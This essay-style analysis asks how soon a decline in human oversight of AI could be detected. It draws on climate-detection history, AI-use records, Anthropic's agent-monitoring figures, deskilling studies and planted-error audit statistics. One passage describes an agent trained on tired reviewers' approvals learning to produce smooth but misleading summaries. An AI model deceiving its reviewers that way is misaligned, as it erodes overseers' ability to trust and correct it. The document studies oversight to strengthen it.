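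A group at NASA made a more specific forecast in 1981. From the previous century's temperature record, they estimated that global temperature typically varied by about 0.1 degrees over ten years. They expected warming from carbon dioxide to exceed one standard deviation of this variation in the 1980s and two in the 1990s. The choice of emissions scenario hardly affected the forecast, because carbon dioxide levels would not differ much between scenarios until after 2000. They allowed for a delay of several years if large volcanoes erupted.

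In 1982 Edward Epstein calculated that a change of the expected size would probably be detectable in surface temperatures within ten years. He thought scientists should be able to detect a change attributable to carbon dioxide by 1986 if they used data from both the troposphere and the stratosphere.

In the IPCC's 1990 report, Wigley and Barnett were more cautious. They assumed that natural variability could be large enough to explain all the warming of the preceding century. They supposed that another 0.5 degrees, making 1 degree in total since the late nineteenth century, would leave the greenhouse effect as the only possible explanation. Warming would reach that level in 2002 if emissions were high and the climate was sensitive, or in 2047 if emissions were low and the climate was insensitive. They described these dates as almost certainly upper limits, because better methods than waiting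 for a large rise in one global average should detect the greenhouse effect sooner.

In 1995 the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the global climate, and Chen and colleagues credit its 2001 assessment with unequivocal detection. The world probably didn't reach 1 degree of warming until the early 2010s, after both assessments, judging by Forster's estimate of 1.26 degrees for 2016–2025.

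NASA's forecast of detection in the 1990s and Madden and Ramanathan's outer limit of 2000 were therefore about right. Epstein's date of 1986 was roughly a decade too early, perhaps partly because the stratospheric records his method needed were still short and poor. This is only a rough check, because the forecasts defined detection differently and the IPCC based its conclusions on expert judgement rather than a fixed threshold.

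Wigley and Barnett also warned that failing to detect the signal did not mean that the greenhouse theory was wrong or that warming would not become a serious problem. If natural variability was as large as they had assumed, the 0.5 degrees or so of observed warming could have been 1 degree of greenhouse warming partly offset by 0.5 degrees of natural cooling. The tests available in 1990 had so little power that finding no signal was only weak evidence against the theory.

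Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, three years before the IPCC reported a discernible human influence on climate. They could act before detection because the basic physics of greenhouse gases was already well established. The theory that people will gradually lose control of AI is much less well established, so governments would have weaker grounds for acting before a decline in oversight had been detected.

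## Reading the records of how people use and supervise AI

Several records show how people use and supervise AI, but most cover little more than a year. The record with the best baseline is a count of words in biomedical papers. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so papers from before then show how often scientists used each word when hardly any of them had a chatbot to help.

### Vocabulary as a trace of AI use

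In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues examined more than 15 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Certain style words became much more common after chatbots arrived. They estimated from the excess use of these words that at least 13.5 percent of 2024 abstracts, and at least 40 percent in some groups of papers, had gone through a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

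In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak improved the method and applied it to about 1.2 million full papers. For each word, they fitted a straight line to its monthly use from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to 2025 to estimate its use without AI. By December 2025, 50 percent of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33 percent. The gap means AI had altered at least 17 percent of abstracts.

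The minimum is actually higher, because some of the abstracts that AI altered would have contained "these" anyway. Let β be the share of abstracts written with AI help, p the share expected to contain the word without AI, and r the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it. The observed share, q, is then

q = (1 − β)p + βr

which gives β = (q − p)/(r − p). Nobody can observe r, but it can't be more than 1, so β is at least (q − p)/(1 − p). For "these", that is 0.17/0.67, or about 25 percent.

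Searching for a single word misses many AI-assisted abstracts, so Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers containing any word from a longer list. A list of 200 rare words gave a minimum of only 11 percent, because many AI-assisted abstracts contain none of them. Adding common words brings r closer to 1 and the minimum closer to the true share. But nearly every paper would contain one of those words even without AI, which leaves few papers in which AI could change the count and makes the estimate unstable. They rejected any list with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and used the highest minimum from the remaining lists. In simulations where they knew the true share, the method came within 2 percentage points of it.

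| Estimated share with AI help | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 2023 estimate for abstracts was more than four standard errors above zero, and the share has kept rising. AI use in abstracts therefore emerged within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

The standard errors may not include all the ordinary variation in scientific vocabulary, but earlier years give an idea of its size, much as a climate model's control run does for natural climate variability. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary version of the 2025 paper, repeated the calculation for each year from 2013. Until 2019, no word exceeded its expected use by more than 1 percentage point, but in 2024 "potential" exceeded its expected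 use by 4.5 points.

The Covid pandemic also changed scientists' vocabulary, with gaps of up to 3.7 points, but it affected different kinds of words. Almost all of the pandemic's excess words were about subject matter, such as "respiratory", while almost all of those in 2024 were matters of style, and two thirds of the style words were verbs. The excess of style words works as a fingerprint of AI, because a new disease gives scientists no reason to write "delves" more often.

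The baseline becomes less useful with time. The preliminary version projected each word's use from 2021 and 2022 alone. If the noise in each year is independent, a line through those two values has 3.6 times the noise of a single year when extended to 2024. A line through five yearly values would have 1.3 times the noise in 2024, but 3.2 times by 2030. Scientists' writing habits may also have changed by then. Some may pick up phrases from chatbots while others avoid words that sound like AI, and Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger.

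The change of method also creates a break in the record. For 2024, the older method puts AI use at 13.5 percent of abstracts and the newer one at 31 percent. By the newer method, AI use roughly doubled to 68 percent by December 2025. Comparing that figure with the older method's 2024 figure would make the increase look fivefold.

A shift in who publishes could also change the overall share. In 2025, the estimated share was 37 percent for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72 percent for the rest. If ten percent of all papers moved from the first group to the second, the overall share would rise by about 3.5 points, even if neither group used AI more.

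None of this measures oversight. An author who has a chatbot correct the grammar and then checks every sentence counts the same as one who pastes in whatever it produces. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that invented references are becoming more common, which suggests that some authors don't check carefully, but the word counts can't show how many.

### AI's share of research at Anthropic

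A faster change occurred at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI performs, how a company divides its computing power, and how well people and monitoring systems oversee AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as running code. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the measurements, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from below 1 percent in February.

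To produce the estimate, the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did, using a scale from 0 to 5 proposed by the research group Epoch AI. At level 4, AI does most of a task from general instructions while people only supervise. At level 5, AI does the task without people. Claude had not reached level 5 in any of the work measured.

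Random variation is a poor explanation for a rise of 25 points in six months. For the signal-to-noise ratio to stay below 2, the noise would have to exceed 12 points, and a share that started below 1 percent can't have been varying by that much.

A consistent error in the ratings is harder to rule out. More than 90 percent of the work was rated "collaboration" or higher, so at least 64 percent was collaborative without being led by Claude. If a slightly more generous rater moved a tenth of that work up a level, the share led by Claude would rise from 26 percent to about 32. The list of tasks might also suit July better than February, because it could omit work that people had stopped doing by July. Neither problem seems large enough to produce the whole increase, but the exact rate of growth is uncertain.

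Outsiders have had some access to Anthropic's evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can see METR's broad conclusions but can't repeat most of its analysis.

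The same measurements include figures on oversight. IT之家 reports that an automated monitor blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or roughly one in 47,000. Another monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, go to human reviewers.

Those figures could begin a useful series, but one month of data is too little to show a trend. Like the override rate, the block rate could fall for good or bad reasons. If the agents' workload grew, reviewing 50 transcripts a week would cover a smaller share of their work.

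### How programmers supervise a coding agent

Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

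The horizontal axis of the graph is the number of sessions a person has had, so the apparent steady fall in supervision is not necessarily a fall over time. The graph includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months must have averaged about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have differed from other people from the start.

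A rise like this could occur even if nobody changed their habits. Suppose that of 100 new users, 20 always use automatic approval and 80 never do. If all of the first group but only 30 of the second reach 750 sessions, the rate rises from 20 percent to 40 percent (20 of 50). The real increase probably reflects some learning too. Anthropic attributes it to gradually growing trust, and partly to people changing a default setting they never wanted.

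The reverse can happen in a record organised by date. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Suppose that before such a doubling, half the users were experienced and used automatic approval in 40 percent of sessions, while the other half were new and used it in 20 percent, for an average of 30 percent. If all the additional users were new, the average would drop to 25 percent, although nobody had started checking more. Comparing people with the same experience at different dates, such as everyone's fiftieth session in October and in January, would avoid most of this problem.

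Experienced users interrupt Claude more often, which complicates the idea that they supervise it less. People with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. A turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops. Users who approve each action rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse the next step, while users who let the agent run have to watch it and step in. Anthropic therefore interprets the increases in letting the agent run and in interrupting it as a change in the style of supervision.

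That interpretation is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether people catch the errors that matter. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections. Another 17 percent occurred because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more interruptions even if users paid the same amount of attention.

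The study does include some changes over calendar time. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The 39 percent drop in interventions could therefore easily mean that the agent needed less correction, rather than that oversight weakened.

An apparent trend can reverse quickly, as it did for the longest turns. The top 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. The increase was smooth across new model releases, which Anthropic takes as evidence that better models weren't the only cause. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter, which may be explained by an influx of new users and the return from holiday projects to ordinary work. The median turn stayed between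 40 and 55 seconds throughout, showing almost no trend.

Automatic approval can't have a pre-AI baseline, because there were no agent actions to approve before agents existed. The nearest equivalent would be how closely programmers used to check the work of junior colleagues, which is a different task.

A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That extends the period to seven months, but the average is 1.7 sessions per person, so the analysis can't show how most individuals changed.

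### Conversations that users chose to rate

*Who's in Charge?* covers a longer period and a more personal kind of dependence. It measures disempowerment potential, which applies to conversations that could leave users with false beliefs or in which they hand moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. In severe cases, users asked Claude what to do at nearly every step of their lives. The study also tracked signs of reliance, such as distress when the AI was unavailable.

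The main sample contains 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, so it can't show a trend. The evidence that moderate and severe cases increased comes from the conversations with user feedback, which run from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The increase appeared to be steepest after May 2025.

Privacy makes it hard to build such a record from ordinary conversations. A company that deletes conversations after a short time can't apply a new measure to those from last year. Conversations with ratings may be among the few that are kept, but the people who rate them aren't a random sample of users, and the mix of raters may change over time.

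Users' reasons for rating conversations can also change. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were rated more favorably than average. If users became more likely to rate conversations they liked, the sample would contain more of these conversations even if they were no more common overall.

A change in the mix of subjects could have a similar effect. In the December sample, about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. If a tenth of all conversations moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 percentage points, even if the rate within each subject stayed the same. Calculating the trend separately for each subject would remove this effect, but not the effect of a change in who talks about each subject.

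The noise is hard to judge from five quarters of data, and it depends on which cases the researchers count. The most common severe form appeared in 0.076 percent of the December conversations. A monthly sample of 10,000 would contain about eight such cases, and chance alone would typically move the count up or down by about three. Including moderate cases gives a much steadier series, but the result then depends more on the AI model that classifies the conversations. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one and add it to the total.

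The steeper rise after May coincided with the release of the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the steeper rise to these models, because other things, such as users' trust in AI, may have changed at about the same time. A change in trend that someone picks out after seeing the data is also weaker evidence than it looks, as in the dispute over accelerating global warming. This record is also little more than a year long.

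People relied too heavily on friends, gurus and horoscopes long before chatbots existed. A comparable baseline would need to show how often they did so, but most private conversations from that time left no record. The study can suggest that such reliance on Claude became more common among people who gave feedback. It can't establish whether people now hand over more decisions overall or have partly replaced other advisers with Claude.

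### Human review of code

Code review, in which one programmer reads another's changes before they join the shared code, is more likely to provide a baseline. Many software teams kept review records for years before they used coding agents, often including the time of each approval and the text of each comment. A dataset that followed the same projects from before they used agents could show how many changes reviewers approved without comment, how long reviews took, and how often teams later had to reverse a change.

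Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. That figure doesn't measure how carefully people reviewed the agents' work. To measure this, researchers would need to know which changes came from agents, but programmers can submit an agent's code under their own names. Researchers would also need to separate people's comments from those of automated reviewers.

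The average could mislead even if every label were correct. Suppose reviewers approve 10 percent of human-written changes and 30 percent of agent-written changes without comment. If the agents' share of the work grows from 10 to 60 percent, the share of all changes approved without comment rises from 12 to 22 percent, although reviewers treat each kind as before. This change in the mix may itself be the problem, because more of the code now comes from a source that people check less. A researcher who dismissed the rise as a change in the mix, as with the subjects of conversations, could miss that.

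Reviewers might also reasonably comment less if the agents' work is better. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. If agents are improving that quickly, anyone reading records of how often reviewers object also needs a separate measure of how many errors there were to find.

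### Why AI use emerges before a loss of control

| Record | Length | Change | Noise | Pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI help in biomedical abstracts | Three years after a five-year baseline | 9% in 2023 to 53% in 2025 | Standard errors of 1 to 2 points | Yes |
| Research led by Claude at Anthropic | Six months | Under 1% to 26% | Too small to explain the rise | Effectively zero |
| Automatic approval in Claude Code | About five months | 20% to over 40% of sessions, by experience | Mixed with differences between users | None possible |
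| Disempowerment potential in rated conversations | About a year | Apparent rise, steeper after May 2025 | Hard to judge from so short a record | None |
| Human review of code | Could span years before and after agents | Depends on the projects chosen | Can be estimated from years before agents | Yes, where teams kept records |

AI use is easy to detect partly because it starts from zero. Before language models existed, no papers were written with their help, so the share had no natural variability. Almost any measurable amount therefore stands out, and because adoption is rapid, it does so within months. If the measurement method has an error of 2 percentage points, a share growing by 2 points a month reaches a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 in two months.

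Human oversight has no such starting point, because reviewers missed errors before AI too, and the number they missed varied. A decline in oversight may also be much slower than the spread of the tools, since a company can give everyone an agent in a week but its experienced staff will take years to retire.

Researchers also can't tell from the records whether a programmer approves everything automatically but could still write the code alone, or reads every line but no longer understands enough to object. So none of the five alone shows that anyone has lost control. Showing that would require testing how well people work without the AI.

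Combining records would still narrow the possible explanations. If automatic approval rose while interruptions increased and few errors reached the finished software, a new style of supervision would be a good explanation. It would be much harder to defend if interruptions fell instead and teams had to reverse more of the changes they had approved.

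## Testing whether people can still oversee without AI

Once a team uses AI for every task, its records no longer show how well its people would manage without it. The team's results can improve while its reviewers' skill fades, as in Gan and Gan's model. The only way to tell whether the team has become dependent is to measure its unassisted performance, meaning how well people do or check the work when the AI is withheld.

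People's performance without AI probably changes more slowly than their use of AI. To observe a decline, someone has to take the AI away for a while and measure what people can do. Four Polish clinics did this during a trial with a different purpose.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

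Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared this rate before and after the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The clinics introduced the system between 25 November and 14 December 2021, then switched it on or off at random by date, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The study counted only unassisted colonoscopies from about three months before and after the introduction, and left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies with the system in place. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

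Before the introduction, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

If sampling error is the only noise, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.284 × 0.716/795 + 0.224 × 0.776/648) = 0.023

or 2.3 points, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2.6. But detection rates may also vary between one quarter and the next for reasons unrelated to AI. If that variation had a standard deviation of 2 points in each period, the total noise would be 3.6 points and the ratio 1.7. Even 1.4 points would bring the ratio just below 2. The study has only one period before AI, so nobody can estimate this part of the noise from its data.

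The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, 0.063 compared with 0.062. These growths matter most, but they are so rare that the data can't rule out an increase or decrease of nearly half.

### Other explanations for the drop

The clinics also became much busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), suggested that the extra work might explain the lower detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The suspension could have changed both how rushed the doctors were and which patients they saw.

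The recorded differences between the two groups of patients are too small to account for the drop. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones. The share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 points for age alone to lower the overall rate by 6 points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, and that would have raised the rate. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower in the second group after adjusting for age and sex.

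Adjustment can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. The clinics recorded no reason for 37 percent of the colonoscopies. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, which show how long doctors spent looking. Shorter inspections could reflect a heavier workload or doctors who had become less careful.

The colonoscopies done with AI don't show whether the doctors' skill declined. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those patients, compared with 28.4 percent without AI a few months earlier. Their skill may have declined, with the AI making up for part of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, with the AI helping a little.

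van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, argue that doctors may be moving their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is genuine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the evidence on AI and doctors' diagnoses and likewise treats the result as an early signal.

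### Two studies that found no decline

A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7 percent of 1,753 colonoscopies before AI and in 30.0 percent of 1,521 after its removal.

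Among the six experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with Poland, the rate fell from 28.3 to 27.2 percent. Allowing for sampling error, the 95 percent range for that change runs from a drop of 4.9 points to a rise of 2.7, which excludes a 6-point drop but not a 4-point one.

Individual doctors' rates changed much more, from a drop of 10 points to a rise of 13. Chance would produce swings of about that size, since many of the doctors did only about 100 colonoscopies in each phase. A hospital that judged each doctor separately could easily find several who seemed to have lost skill and several who seemed to have improved.

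Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be a temporary habit that fades once doctors stop using AI. That would make dependence less worrying, because people could recover the skill, but they might still perform poorly just after the AI failed unexpectedly.

A three-year study at one Japanese hospital fits that explanation less well. For *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) installed AI in half of the examination rooms and compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But three years of ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning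 and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

Together, the three studies give little reason to think that experienced doctors lose much lasting skill at finding growths within a few months. None followed doctors who had used AI on every patient for years, which would test dependence better.

### What randomised experiments found

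Experiments outside medicine can separate the effect of AI from other changes because they randomly assign who gets it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems and then removed it without warning. These participants solved 57 percent of the next three problems, compared with 74 percent for people who had never had the assistant.

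Part of that gap may have come from how the team selected participants. It excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test with the assistant's answers. A second experiment, with a final sample of 585 people, used an unassisted test at the start instead. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. Participants solved 71 percent of the problems after working with AI, compared with 77 percent for those who had worked without it. People who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. They chose how to use the assistant, so the AI may not have caused this difference.

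*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in an experiment with 124 people who solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI available. In the final phase, accuracy was about the same whether or not people had been offered AI, but those who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those offered none. Participants had become faster and more accurate overall, so the AI may have slowed learning, but it did not erase a skill.

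Wu and colleagues also tried to predict people's final performance from how well they had done while AI was available. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't. An organisation that judged its staff's unassisted ability by their assisted results would probably overestimate it.

These experiments lasted about an hour or less, and evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy just after using AI declined from week to week. The study had no group without AI, so boredom might explain the decline. The same paper cites an analysis of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. Schools could observe the difference because they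 already hold exams without AI, which few workplaces do.

People may also get worse at checking others' work. According to *Brainrot* (2026), Shen and Tamkin tested 52 software engineers and found that those with access to AI were worse at reading and debugging code. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), hospital staff reported losing skill in manual planning and quality checks after about six months with an AI system. These self-reports are useful for deciding what to test, but people may overestimate or underestimate their own ability.

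### Pilots and people who supervise AI agents

Aviation has the longest experience with this problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots who relied on automation largely kept their manual flying skills but became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Budzyń and his colleagues cite a 2016 study in which manual skills had declined too. A test of hand flying alone could still miss the first abilities to fade. Similarly, testing only whether someone who reviews an AI's code can still write a function could miss a decline in their ability to work out why a system has failed.

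*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies the same concern to people who supervise AI agents. It draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves operators with less practice and less knowledge of what is going on, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. The paper cites evidence that experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would actually do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users treated fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. People who had to approve many actions in a row stopped paying close attention.

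Much of this evidence describes how people supervise AI at one point in time, so it is stronger evidence that oversight is weak than that it is declining. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It argues that agents are different because they take actions that people have to authorise, whereas a search engine only returns results for people to judge. It also argues that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Testing the same reviewers repeatedly could show whether they are adapting.

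The paper also describes how poor oversight could lead to even worse oversight. If a company trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired reviewer who approves a smooth but misleading summary teaches the agent to write more like it.

### Comparing people with and without AI

Organisations can give AI to some teams and not to others, whereas climate scientists have no second Earth without greenhouse gas emissions to compare with ours. Comparing the two groups of teams largely cancels out anything that affects both, such as a hard winter or a change in the law.

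Suppose the Polish study had included four similar clinics without AI, and their detection rate had fallen from 28 to 24 percent over the same months. Only about 2 points of the 6-point drop would then be due to AI. Adding a comparison group with as many patients as the original clinics would also raise the standard error from 2.3 points to 3.2, so even a full 6-point effect would have a ratio of only 1.9. Restoring the ratio to 2.6 would take twice as many patients in every group.

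Few organisations will keep a useful tool from half their staff for long, but they may accept a staggered introduction, in which all teams get the AI in random order. If 40 hospitals adopted it in groups of ten, one group each quarter, the first ten could be compared with the 30 still without it in the first quarter, 20 in the second and ten in the third. The four Polish clinics all adopted AI within three weeks of each other, and the suspension of screening affected them all soon afterwards. If they had started several months apart, some would have gone through the suspension without AI.

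Once the last group adopts the AI, however, there is no group without it left for comparison. Skills that take years to fade would hardly have changed by then, so a staggered introduction needs some way to continue the measurements afterward.

One test is to keep withholding the AI on randomly chosen days, as the Polish clinics did. Comparing days with and without AI in the same month shows how much the AI helps, and tracking the days without it shows whether unassisted performance is changing. But people also get practice on those days. If they work unaided one day in five, they may keep a skill that colleagues elsewhere are losing, and the test will understate the decline.

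Unplanned interruptions can provide a rough substitute. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study of Italian programmers during their country's temporary ban on ChatGPT. The study found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their output, though less experienced programmers improved. The ban came early in the spread of chatbots, so programmers had little time to become dependent on them. A major outage also interrupted ChatGPT in November 2025. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) later used diaries and interviews to study office workers who gave up such tools for four days. It identified gaps in their working practices, but diaries can't show how many errors people would have caught.

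### Planting errors for reviewers to find

A reviewer who finds five errors in a month of ordinary work might have missed none or fifty. Someone who plants 20 known errors among the real work can calculate the share the reviewer catches.

The ability being tested determines which errors to plant and whether the AI should be on. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between taking over when an AI fails, detecting its errors, and combining human and AI judgement so that the pair does better than either alone. Testing whether people can take over requires them to do the whole task with the AI off. Planted errors suit tests of error detection. Testing combined judgement requires scores for the people alone, the AI alone and both together.

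Small declines take large tests to detect. Suppose one group of reviewers catches 80 percent of planted errors and another catches 75 percent. For a test at the usual 95 percent level with 90 percent power, the number of errors needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25)/0.05² ≈ 1,460

This assumes that the results are independent. But some reviewers are better than others, so 20 results from one person contain less information than one result from each of 20 people. If every reviewer sees m errors and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reviewer, the number of results needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 errors each and a correlation of 0.05, it nearly doubles.

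| Share caught by the two groups | Errors per group if independent | Errors per group with 20 per reviewer, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 75% | 1,460 | 2,850 |
| 80% and 70% | 390 | 760 |
| 80% and 60% | 105 | 205 |

Planting more errors can't make up for having too few reviewers. At a correlation of 0.05, a group of 20 reviewers never provides more information than 400 independent results, however many errors they see. Detecting the 5-point difference would take at least 73 reviewers in each group. Testing the same people before and after they start using AI reduces the problem, because lasting differences between them cancel out, as they did between the Norwegian doctors. But other changes over time can then affect the result, so the best design would test the same people repeatedly and include a group without AI.

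### What can go wrong

People in the comparison group may use AI anyway. If 30 percent of them use it as much as the other group does, a real effect of 5 points will measure as 3.5, and detecting it will take about twice as many results. An organisation can check its logs or ask people whether they used AI, but they may not admit to using a tool they were told to avoid.

Withholding AI can also harm the people it would have helped. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, breast screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method. At those rates, screening 10,000 women without AI to test the doctors would leave about 14 more cancers undetected. Hospitals can avoid this by testing doctors on old scans whose results are known, although doctors may work differently when no patient depends on them.

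Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and someone has to make sure none reaches a patient or a customer. If each takes 15 minutes to review, the 2,920 errors in the smallest version of the 5-point test would take 730 hours. A team that plants ten errors a month would collect only a small fraction of the data it needs, so many teams would have to use the same test and pool their results.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Suppose they spot 40 percent of the planted errors as artificial and catch all of those. If the share they catch of the rest falls from 80 to 75 percent, the measured rate falls only from 88 to 85 percent, and detecting the change takes about 2,700 errors per group instead of 1,460. Real mistakes from past work would be harder to recognise as tests, but they may not include the kinds that newer AI systems make.

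*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends giving reviewers who miss planted errors a break, different work or retraining. It also warns that the tests are a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use to judge performance. Reviewers who feared for their jobs would have good reason to hunt for the planted errors and pay less attention to everything else. Their scores could then improve while they missed more real errors.

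## Estimating when a decline in human oversight would show

Even if reviewers took every test honestly, a slow decline in their ability could take decades to distinguish from chance. The three cases below estimate how long a trend would take to detect in three kinds of record: how often people let AI work without approving its actions, how many planted errors they catch unaided, and how many serious failures they miss. Every trend and starting level is an assumption chosen to illustrate the arithmetic, and none comes from a measured decline in a real workplace. All three cases use a statistical test at the 95 percent level with 90 percent power.

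### Three illustrative cases

In case A, a company records each month what share of its AI sessions run without human approval. Assume that the share rises by 10 percentage points a year, that the monthly figures typically stray from the trend by 2 points, and that the autocorrelation is 0.5. The monthly formula from Weatherhead and colleagues then gives

[3.3 × (2/10) × √(1.5/0.5)]^(2/3) ≈ 1.1 years

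This estimate is rough because the formula suits longer records. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, thirteen months of data contain only about as much information as four independent values, and a sample that small needs a stricter test. With that test, the wait is about a year and a half. The company would also have to estimate the autocorrelation, and if it used 12 months of data to do so, the plausible wait would range from about half a year to two years.

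In case B, an organisation tests its reviewers once a year by switching off the AI and planting 100 errors in their work. Assume that they catch 80 percent at first and that this share falls by 0.5 points a year. If the only noise is chance in which errors they happen to catch, its standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. That is eight times the yearly decline, so the annual formula gives

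5.1 × 8^(2/3) ≈ 20 years

Planting 400 errors a year halves the noise and shortens the wait to 13 years, and planting 1,600 shortens it to about 8 years. Li and colleagues recommend the simple formula only for records of about 15 values or more. A fuller calculation adds about a year to the shortest of these waits if the organisation has to estimate the noise from the audits.

Larger audits shorten the wait only while sampling is the main source of noise. If staff turnover and hard years also move the reviewers' true catch rate by 2 points from one year to the next, the wait with 1,600 planted errors is 14 years instead of 8. Planting more errors could not bring it below about 13 years.

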